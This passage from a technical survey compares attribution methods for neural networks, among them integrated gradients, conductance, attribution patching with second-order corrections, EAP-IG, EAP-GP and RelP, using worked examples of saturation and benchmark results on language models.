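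For images, they measured how much of the total score fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside the box than plain gradients did on 82 of 100 images, by 8.4 percentage points on average. They also blacked out the top-ranked pixels, and the probability fell further when integrated gradients had chosen them. They cautioned that the probability may fall simply because the blacked-out images look unnatural, unlike anything the network was trained on.

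### Inputs that replace or need each other

With several inputs, completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among them. An example is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing either input alone leaves a sum of 1 and an output of 1, so exact single removals also give zero for each input, even though removing both would lower the output to 0.

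On the path from the baseline, both inputs equal α, and their sum reaches the cap at α = ½. Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each input therefore gets a score of ½, and the two scores sum to the whole output.

In a 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues use an equivalent network to argue that gradients and single removals both underestimate saturated inputs. But a score of ½ is a share of a joint effect and does not predict the effect of removing one input. The shares also depend on the rule used to divide the effect. At the point (3, 1), integrated gradients assign ¾ and ¼, in proportion to the size of the inputs. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, assigns ½ to each because either one can reach the cap alone.

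The 2017 paper also includes a harder case, min(x₁, x₂), where the output needs both inputs. On the straight path from zero to the point (2, 1), x₂ is always the smaller input, so the output equals x₂ and the gradient for x₁ is zero. Integrated gradients therefore assigns all the credit to x₂, even though setting x₁ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The score for x₁ is a false negative, although the scores still add up to the output.

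| Function and point | Input | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | Fall in output if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (2, 1) | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### DeepLIFT and conductance

DeepLIFT, the method in both of Shrikumar's papers, runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, rather than following a path between them, and records every neuron's activation in each run. For each activation function, it divides the change in output by the change in input, and uses this ratio where ordinary backpropagation would use the local slope. It then multiplies the ratios backwards through the network in a single pass. In the first example above, the sum goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and each input gets ½. The query-key correction applies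 a similar idea to attention.

DeepLIFT's basic rule fails on min(x₁, x₂) in the same way as integrated gradients. A variant called RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input half the credit. One test used simulated DNA and a network trained to detect whether a sequence contained two particular patterns. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and the basic rule sometimes missed one of the patterns when the answer depended on both, and RevealCancel corrected this.

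From their test on handwritten digits, however, the researchers concluded that saturation was not common on that task. The network was 99.2% accurate, but integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input at finding the pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that the gradients have gone flat.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function. The objection matters less when scoring internal components, since the two networks may have different components.

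Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons under the name conductance. For a neuron with activation y, the formula reduces to

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα.

At each point on the path, conductance multiplies the output's sensitivity to the neuron by how fast the neuron's activation is changing. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to the change in output. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron's activation is y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Gradient-times-activation is zero because y is above the cap of 1, while conductance is 1.

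Dhamdhere and colleagues add that gradient-times-activation can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to 1, then falls by 0.1 for each additional unit of activation. At an activation of 3, the output is 0.8 and the slope is −0.1, so gradient-times-activation is −0.3 and the neuron appears to hurt the answer. But setting the activation to zero would lower the output by 0.8, which matches the neuron's conductance of +0.8 from a zero baseline.

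Their experiments are less favourable to conductance than these examples. They removed filters (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image) from Inception one at a time and measured the fall in the top label's logit. These falls had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient-times-activation. In a network that judged the sentiment of reviews, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.99. The researchers regard the advantage of gradient-times-activation as an artefact, because removing one filter resembles taking a gradient. But if importance is defined as the effect of removing a component, that resemblance is desirable. In Inception, they also tested only filters that already ranked in the top ten for an image, so the result gives little information about important filters with low scores.

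Conductance did better than gradient-times-activation at a different task, choosing filters that a simple classifier could use to tell image labels apart. With five filters, the classifier was 69% accurate using those chosen by conductance and 57% accurate using those chosen by gradient-times-activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%.

### How flat stretches get back into the score

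Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the long, nearly flat part of the path can contribute larger scores to an integrated gradient than the steep part. In Inception-v3, a later version of the network, the target logit reached 90% of its total rise after 28% of the path on average. The score vector from the rest of the path was about 2.5 times as long as the one from the steep part. The ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8 in two other image networks.

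By completeness, the scores from the flat part sum to only a tenth of the change in output. Individual scores can still be large because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. The full maps were more similar to the flat part's map (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the steep part's (0.63).

Split Integrated Gradients, their proposed fix, keeps only the steep part of the path. To test it, they blacked out pixels from the top and from the bottom of each ranking and measured the gap between the two curves, where a bigger gap is better. On Inception-v3, the steep part scored 0.284, the full path 0.249 and the flat part 0.157. Removing the flat part helped, but the full path already scored much better than the flat part alone.

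*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sharp cut-off with a weight. It multiplies each gradient by dF/dα, which is how fast the output is changing at that point, and takes more samples where the output changes quickly. Fifty samples placed this way gave maps as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. The method beat ordinary integrated gradients and three other variants, including the split version, on standard tests with three image networks.

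Weighting the gradient by dF/dα can distort both the size and the sign of the scores. In the example min(1, x₁ + x₂), dF/dα is 2 over the first half of the path, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the change in output. Where the output falls along the path, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of the gradient. With F = −x, for example, x gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. The paper's theoretical guarantees assume a function that never decreases.

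Treating every flat stretch as noise is also risky. An output can stay flat because nothing is happening or because one component raises the answer as fast as another lowers it. Language models do contain opposing components, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. The image results suggest that the flat stretches added mostly noise there, but they don't show whether the same is true for attention heads.

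### Choosing the baseline

Every score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so an input that equals its baseline value gets zero whatever its gradient. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, illustrate this with a photograph of a Doberman, where a black baseline gives the dog's black pixels no credit and credits the white background instead. They list blurred images, random noise and samples of training data among the alternative baselines, and note that there is no consensus on which is best. Their method generates a baseline for each image by changing the image step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from another class. These steps also serve as the integration path.

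The choice of baseline can completely change the scores. In min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), a baseline of (1, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero, because the output is already at its cap when the path begins. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline based on the difference one wants to measure. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter as the baseline, or averaged the scores over several baselines made by shuffling the sequence.

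Choosing a baseline is harder for language models. A vector of zeros is a common baseline for a word, but ordinary next-word models are not trained on such inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that scores be defined using states the model was trained on, such as a mask token for a model trained with masks. A contrast prompt avoids part of the problem because its activations come from real text, but the points between the two prompts are still blends that no text would produce.

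### Networks with known answers

All these tests are limited because nobody knows for certain which parts of an image a trained network uses. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of small LSTMs by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contained any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc in that order, possibly with other letters in between. Hao built two networks that solved it perfectly. One counted letters and pairs, and the other imitated an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.

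Hao could adjust how saturated the counting network was. On the string "accb", gradient-times-input scored every letter zero once the saturation setting reached 8, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at 64. This is direct evidence that integrating along a path helps with saturation. However, the integrated gradients maps differed visibly between settings of 8, 16 and 64, even though the networks' counter updates differed by less than 0.001.

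To compare the methods numerically, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until none of the pairs remained. The table gives the average share of the string removed across 100 random strings, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Effect of zeroing each letter | 61.8% | 52.6% |
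| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but were barely better than chance on the automaton, even though both networks assign every string the same class. Only zeroing each letter and measuring the effect did much better than chance on both.

On a third network, which predicted the next closing bracket, plain gradients, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients all gave zero everywhere. An exact integral would account for any change in the output, so the sampled points probably missed a very steep jump. If the output rises within a thousandth of the path, a hundred evenly spaced samples will probably all fall where it is flat. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output reveals this failure. Hao's networks are probably more extreme than most trained ones,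 since their weights were chosen to make the functions behave almost like switches.

### Tests on language models

Researchers still use integrated gradients on language models, including on the connections between components. Franco and colleagues use them to trace what caused an attention weight. Their path scales all of a head's scores from zero, where every word has equal weight, to their actual values in 64 steps. At each step, they compare what a component adds to the chosen word's score with the weighted average of what it adds to all the words' scores. A component that raises every score equally therefore gets no credit.

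Recent evidence is unfavourable to using these methods to score the words of a prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Each model completed English passages and translated from German, giving twelve comparisons.

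Integrated gradients, with 20 points on the path, were clearly worse than gradient-times-input in six of the twelve tests. The two methods were within 0.01 of each other in five others, and integrated gradients were clearly better only in translation by Gemma-3 4B. The largest gap was on the English passages with Gemma-3 1B, where removing the tokens chosen by gradient-times-input lowered the log-probability by 1.56, compared with 0.69 for those chosen by integrated gradients. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best method may depend on a model's architecture. Gemma-3 mixes attention over nearby text with attention over the whole context, which might explain why integrated gradients did better on that one translation test, but they leave the question open.

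The new methods in that paper beat both of these in most cases, using only gradients at the actual input. One finds the direction in which the model's whole output distribution changes most easily and scores each token by its influence in that direction. Since the gradient of KL divergence is zero on the intact run, this method uses the curvature there instead. Its success suggests that saturation was not the main obstacle to ranking tokens on these tasks.

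Some evaluations of token scores are also flawed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a 2026 paper, points out that when a token's score sets its probability of staying in the prompt, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by removing a fixed share of tokens for every method.

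The results differ for components inside the network. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranked components by several methods, kept the top-ranked ones and replaced the rest with activations from a contrast prompt. One of its measures gives higher scores to small circuits that still favour the right answer. On this measure, integrated gradients scored slightly higher than the paper's own method for some kinds of component and lower for others. The paper treats gradient-times-input as a weak baseline. Its version of gradient-times-input subtracts the contrast activation first, so it is the same method as attribution patching.

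The gradient methods that performed poorly gave different results from the paper's own method for MLP blocks, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, but not for attention heads. A variant of integrated gradients that picks random points on the path gave rankings close to those of the strongest methods. Its path runs between two matched prompts rather than from a blank baseline, which may be one reason path methods worked better here than with tokens.

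Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking of components by repeatedly mixing clean and contrast activations, checking how well the behaviour survives, and adjusting each component's score. The first training step is, on average, equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, and later steps can move the ranking away from it. The method came first on a second measure, the average fraction of the original logit difference that survives as the share of components kept grows from 0.1% to 100%. That measure gives most weight to large circuits, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25. It can also exceed 1, because a partial circuit can produce a larger logit difference than the full model.

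Correct sums also don't guarantee that the individual scores are informative. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a word's probability among a language model's layers, and the shares add up to the total change to within about one part in ten thousand. But a layer's share depends on which other layers the analyst includes. Arora and colleagues cite a more general 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. It covers every method, including integrated gradients, whose scores are complete and linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Any such method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near its input. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in trained models.

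## How wrong is attribution patching in language models, and which corrections help?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by treating everything after it as linear. Nanda argued in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, that this estimate should be close. One head's output is a single term in the running total that a transformer builds up, so patching it is usually a small change, and most of the steps that follow are additions and multiplications by fixed weights. The method is also much faster than patching each component separately. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster.

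Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. The two methods agreed well for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most whole layers. They disagreed badly for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Patches to these are large changes, so the straight-line estimate has to extrapolate much further.

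Nanda also expected the method to fail when a patch moves an attention weight, a neuron or a confident prediction out of a saturated region. He considered the resulting misses worse than false alarms. A researcher can rule out false alarms by exactly patching the top-ranked components, but nobody tests the components near the bottom. His own check tested saturation only mildly, since GPT-2 small's logit difference on the task is only about 3.

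In online discussions, some practitioners say that gradient scores, especially integrated gradients, are almost identical to the effects of removing components one at a time. Others reply that the exceptions may be the most important cases, because softmaxes tend to saturate where a network has learned to do something reliably.

### Errors on the largest effects

Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name (such as Mary or John), completing a later year, and completing a fact. They made the contrast prompts by swapping the names in the first task and replacing one early token with a random one in the other two. For each combination, they took the five heads with the largest exact patch effects, averaged attribution patching's absolute error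 over them, and divided by the range of the exact effects.

The error was 15% to 22% on names, 7% to 44% on years and 42% to 69% on facts. The 7% figure, from Gemma-2 2B, is the least reliable because, according to the paper, the years task doesn't fit the way Gemma splits two-digit numbers into tokens.

Attribution patching often ranked the heads incorrectly too. Its errors in size would matter less if the ranking were right. On names, its top five heads included 78% to 88% of the true top five, depending on the model. On facts, they included only 31% to 47%.

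The errors were much smaller for the typical head, with a median between 4% and 7% across all the heads in four models. This may explain why practitioners see close agreement. A scatter plot of hundreds of heads looks good when most of the estimates are accurate, even if the estimates for the few most important heads are wrong.

Switching from log-probability to a logit difference does not remove these errors. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 41% with log-probability and 39% with a logit difference. The logit difference corrects how prompts are weighted in an average, but attribution patching still treats the rest of the network as linear.

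In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one important head by a factor of 4.4. Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) detects that a name has occurred twice, which keeps later heads from repeating it. Over 50 prompts, its true patch effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang set the circuit's size at 20 heads. Keeping the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have recovered all of the true top 20 except L4H11.

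### When the gradient has the wrong sign

A gradient can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose that a metric depends on one component's activation a as

M = 2a − a²,

and that a is 1.5. The metric rises until a reaches 1 and then falls, so the component is past the point where more of it helps. The gradient is 2 − 2a = −1. Removing the component changes a by −1.5, so attribution patching predicts that the metric will rise by (−1) × (−1.5) = 1.5. In fact, M falls from 0.75 to 0. A component that supplies the whole of the metric looks harmful, because the gradient measures the effect of slightly more of it, and the effect of losing all of it is a different quantity.

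The missing information is the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes. Let δ be the change in activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Taylor's theorem gives

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, and Zhang and Wang propose adding the second-order term. In the example, the second derivative is −2, so the extra term is ½ × (−2) × 1.5² = −2.25. The corrected estimate is 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, which is exact because M has no terms above second order.

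For a real component with hundreds of dimensions, H is a large matrix, but nobody has to write it out:

1. Run a backward pass to get g, and keep the record of how the program computed it.
2. Multiply g by δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ.
3. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve it.

For one component, this takes about three times the compute of one backward pass. Zhang and Wang also describe a batched version that computes one product for all components together. Each component's share of that product includes its interactions with every other component, so it is not quite the correction for patching that component alone.

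The second-order term raised the estimate for L4H11 from 0.174 to 0.404 and its rank from 27th to 12th. That puts the head back in a 20-head circuit, though the estimate is still only about half the true effect. Across all heads, the correction reduced the typical error by 72% to 90%, depending on the model, but barely changed the overall ranking. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after, so the ranking benefit was limited to a few badly placed heads.

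### A warning score

The two terms also give a warning sign that requires no exact patching. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|.

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. If R is close to 0, curvature hardly matters over the distance of the patch. If R is near 1 or above, curvature could completely change the estimate's size or reverse its sign. The score is 2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5 in the sign-reversal example and 1.32 for L4H11.

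Zhang and Wang suggest a threshold of about 0.3. On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. A threshold can still save compute. On GPT-2 small with names, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute.

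For a saturated component, the reliability score detects the error in the gradient estimate, but the second-order correction removes little of it. Component A in the earlier two-prompt example adds 6 to the logit difference on a prompt where the right answer has a probability of 0.999. Removing it raises the loss by 0.34, but the gradient estimate is only 0.006. The second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p) = 0.000999, so the second-order term is ½ × 0.000999 × 6² = 0.018. Adding this term gives 0.024, which is still about 14 times too small. The reliability score is 0.018 / 0.006 = 3, far above the threshold.

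The shape of the loss curve explains both results. Near a confident answer, the loss shrinks roughly exponentially as the logit difference grows, so its slope and curvature are about equal in size. Both are tiny there, so adding the curvature term changes the estimate little. But their ratio is about 1, which makes R about half the number of logits that the patch moves. When a patch lowers the logit difference from 8 to −2, for example, R is about 5. The tail of an attention softmax has the same shape.

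The score can miss a saturated route if the component has another route that works normally. Suppose an early head adds 0.5 to the logit difference directly and also supplies the key that lets a later head find the right word, with the same leads as before. Losing that key would lower the logit difference by 2.64, but the gradient estimate for this route is 0.010 and the second-order term is 0.050. The total estimate for the head is therefore 0.51, while the true effect is 3.14. This estimate is about six times too small, but it would pass as reliable because the direct route accounts for most of the denominator of R, making R only 0.050 / 0.51, or about 0.1.

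R is undefined where a function is perfectly flat. For example, min(1, x) has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 3, so R is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang automatically flag any zero estimate, which is sensible, but their correction doesn't improve the estimate in this case.

### Taking the patch in steps

When δ is too large for a single step, the multi-step version of the correction divides it into K equal parts, computes the gradient and curvature at the start of each part, and adds up the K estimates. Once the steps are short, the error of each one grows with the cube of its length, so the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Doubling the number of steps then cuts the error to about a quarter.

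For component A, the results are:

| Method | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.006 |
| Second-order, 1 step | 0.024 |
| Second-order, 3 steps | 0.235 |
| Second-order, 5 steps | 0.296 |
| Second-order, 10 steps | 0.327 |
| Exact removal | 0.338 |

The later steps contribute nearly all of the estimate because they start where the model's prediction is no longer certain. Integrated gradients along the same path do at least as well here. Ten plain gradients, taken at the midpoints of ten equal steps, give 0.335 and take about as much compute as five second-order steps.

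A single second-order step can also overshoot. Suppose the model is undecided between two answers, at p = 0.5, and someone removes a component that adds 10 to the logit difference. The loss rises by 9.3, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 5. The second-order term adds ½ × 0.25 × 10² = 12.5, for a total of 17.5, so the correction nearly doubles the error. It overshoots because it applies the curvature at the starting point to the whole change, and the curvature is highest there.

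Similarly, one second-order step raised the error for Pythia-410M on names from 22% to 47%. The table shows this case and some of the others. Each figure is the error on the five largest effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
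| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

With equal compute, the five-step version and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of the nine combinations where Zhang and Wang could run both, and the five-step version did better on the other two. They did not run integrated gradients on the largest models because computing a separate path for each head would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task.

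On facts, the error stayed high with every method. This is odd because, by completeness, integrated gradients for a single head must give the exact patch effect if the steps are small enough. Zhang and Wang therefore treat integrated gradients as a ceiling on accuracy. But on names in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 integration points and 18.5% with 35, and the paper does not explain why more points did not help.

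Very sharp jumps along the path could cause this, as they probably did in the bracket-predicting network that Hao built by hand. Alternatively, the exact measurement and the estimate may describe slightly different interventions. In that case, part of the reported error would not come from the straight-line approximation, and the figures of 42% to 69% on facts would overstate attribution patching's error. The random tokens in those contrast prompts may also make the patches unusually large. When Zhang and Wang instead replaced one landmark with another, the second-order step reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. They did not report the error on the five largest effects for that test.

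### Where the error comes from

With the query-key correction, Kramár and colleagues removed many false negatives by recomputing a single softmax. This seems to conflict with the view that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component, but the two groups tested different kinds of component.

For heads, Zhang and Wang patched the output, which comes after the head's own softmax, so any error in the estimate must arise downstream. The downstream network includes the softmaxes of later heads, and L4H11 affects the answer through them. A saturated softmax in a later head is local to the key that feeds it but downstream of an earlier head that helps write that key. The results for head outputs therefore don't conflict with the finding about queries and keys, and softmax saturation could explain both. Zhang and Wang did not measure how much of the error in head outputs came from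 later softmaxes.

They based the case against local repairs mainly on neurons. The local curvature of a neuron's activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04), and a correction that used only the local curvature had an error above 750%. This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and h = f(z) is its output, the chain rule gives

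d²M/dz² = f″(z) × ∂M/∂h + f′(z)² × ∂²M/∂h².

The first term, the local contribution, includes the factor ∂M/∂h, which measures how much the metric depends on this neuron. The paper's local formula uses f″(z) without that factor. Since the factor varies in size and sign across neurons, the correlation could be close to zero even if all the curvature were local.

Other results in the same paper suggest that local curvature matters a lot for neurons. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, because the input determines the output. Kramár and colleagues also note this, and scored outputs because the gradient is more accurate there. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs. Only the neuron's activation function lies between the two, so it must account for most of the difference. The second-order correction removed 56% of the error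 for inputs but only 2% for outputs.

It is therefore best to score a component after its own nonlinear function. For queries and keys, where that function is a softmax over several words, the query-key correction has the same effect, but neither approach helps when a later function is flat.

### Averaging gradients for a whole circuit

The corrections so far estimate the effect of patching one component alone, but researchers looking for a circuit usually want to know which connections they must keep when they replace all the others. EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' averaged version of edge attribution patching, suits that purpose better. It moves the whole input from one prompt to the other in a few steps and averages each connection's gradient over those steps.

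With one step, EAP-IG is the same as plain edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave a poor circuit for the task of completing a later year, but three or more gave similarly good circuits on every task. They chose five, which takes five times as long as the plain method. Integrated gradients for images usually need between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5% of the true sum.

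They also found that EAP-IG's scores do not closely match the effects of patching connections one at a time, even though its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour well. The earlier example of min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows how both can be true. Accurate estimates of single removals are zero for both inputs, so a circuit built from them would leave out both and fail. Integrated gradients give each input ½, which mispredicts the effect of removing either one alone but leads to a working circuit.

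Zhang and Wang tested this on a standard benchmark that measures how well circuits of increasing size preserve a model's behaviour. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on names, plain edge attribution patching scored 0.27 and EAP-IG scored 1.64, where higher is better. Their five-step correction, applied to one connection at a time, scored 1.76. It scored higher than EAP-IG in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2 2B on names, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the correction scored 2.15. Estimating single effects accurately can evidently produce good circuits too, though not always the best ones.

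With only a few steps along a straight path, some can still fall where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed the gradient for one connection in GPT-2 small on the names task. It stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and changed only in between. A head that attends firmly to one word on the clean prompt and firmly to another on the contrast prompt would produce this pattern. An exact integral would still be correct, because the flat stretches would add nothing to it. But with only five samples, the ones that land in those stretches leave very few to measure the part where the output changes.

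EAP-GP therefore chooses its path as it goes:

1. Start from the clean activation.
2. Measure how far the model's output is from the output that the contrast activation would give.
3. Move the activation a fixed distance in the direction that reduces this gap fastest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the gradients from all the points and multiply by the difference between the clean and contrast activations.

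To compare methods, the researchers kept 2.5% of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and replaced the rest with activations from the contrast prompt. On their scale, 0% is the model's performance on the contrast prompt and 100% is the intact model's performance.

| Method | Names | Years | Time on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
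| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

The gain is large on the names task, but the plain method already did well on the years task. Using more than five steps in EAP-GP sometimes made the circuits worse. Its scores are also not guaranteed to satisfy completeness, because step 4 multiplies by the straight-line difference even though the method follows a path that bends.

With at least 99% of the connections removed, the plain method's circuits for names scored zero. This was partly because the method had selected many heads without selecting any connection into them, and the next stage deleted those heads. Saturated attention could cause this, since a head's output keeps a strong gradient while its queries and keys lose theirs, but the paper does not test whether it did.

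### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. In practice, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, run an ordinary backward pass in which they treat some quantities as constants:

- In a normalisation layer, the number that the layer divides by stays fixed.
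- In a neuron, the ratio of output to input stays fixed and takes the place of the slope.
- In an attention head, the attention weights stay fixed.
- Where the network multiplies two signals together, each gets half the credit.

The normalisation rule addresses a failure that Nanda found in the residual stream. Normalisation divides a vector to give it a standard length, so making the vector slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the result. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and a patch changes it to (0, 1). After normalisation, the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 0) predicts no change in that coordinate, because a small step back along the original vector only shortens it. The rule holds the divisor fixed, which gives the correct estimate, a fall of 1. Nanda had suggested the same repair.

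Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of names prompts in eight models. RelP's largest improvements over attribution patching were for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP layers. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The two methods take the same amount of compute. In a separate test on matching verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, using less compute.

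But RelP does not solve the problem of saturated attention. It holds the attention weights fixed, so no signal flows back to the queries and keys, and they score zero however important they are. The tests covered only the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, where this problem is harder to see. The rule for neurons also fails when a patch switches on a neuron that was off. If the input of a typical neuron goes from −4 to 2, its output rises from almost 0 to 1.95, but the fixed ratio predicts a rise of 0.0002.

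### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, published in October 2026, uses exact patching to learn how attribution patching goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who include both inventors of the second-order correction, noticed that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a component tends to have similar errors across prompts of the same task.

For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

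1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component.
2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and draw a small sample evenly from the groups.
3. Patch the sampled components exactly, and find the median error.
4. Add this median to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patching of the components with the largest estimates.

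The researchers tested Guided-AP on neurons, with 256 exact measurements per layer. The comparison method used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates exactly and left the other estimates uncorrected. In Gemma-2 9B, Guided-AP had 17% less error than this method on names, 26% less on facts and 20% less on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%. Guided-AP also had less error than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings they tested.

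The even sampling in step 2 is essential. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings, because those components were not typical of the rest.

This procedure does little to correct false negatives. Step 4 adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate without changing their order, and step 5 measures only components whose estimates are already large. An important neuron with an estimate near zero is likely to stay near the bottom of the ranking unless the small sample happens to include it. Both Guided-AP and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2 9B, but these were neuron outputs, the kind of component for which attribution patching is most accurate.

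With many prompts, Guided-AP can use a separate correction for each component. It patches some heads exactly on calibration prompts, then adds each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patching on the new prompts. Where the correction helps, calibration saves computation overall after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

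On names in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction made the error 52% larger. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because on each calibration prompt they had measured the heads with the largest estimates first. A head then enters the calibration data mainly on prompts where its estimate is unusually high, so its average error there poorly predicts its error on other prompts. On facts, the calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads and left the other estimates unchanged. A head that looks unimportant on every prompt because its effects run through saturated softmaxes would never enter the calibration data.

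## When does even removing a component fail to show that it matters?

The error figures so far use activation patching as the ground truth, so they measure how closely an estimate matches the effect of replacing one component and rerunning the model. But that effect can be close to zero even for a component that contributes a lot to the model's output. Edin and colleagues explain this with the firing squad, an example from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either bullet would kill him, so he survives only if both soldiers are stopped. Stopping either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time makes it look as if neither caused the death.

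The earlier function min(1, x₁ + x₂) behaves the same way, and so does M = a + b − ab, where a and b are 1 for an active component and 0 for a removed one. With both components active, the gradient is zero, and so is the effect of removing either one. The gradient already estimates the patch effect correctly, so a more accurate estimate would not show that either component matters.

### Two words with the same information

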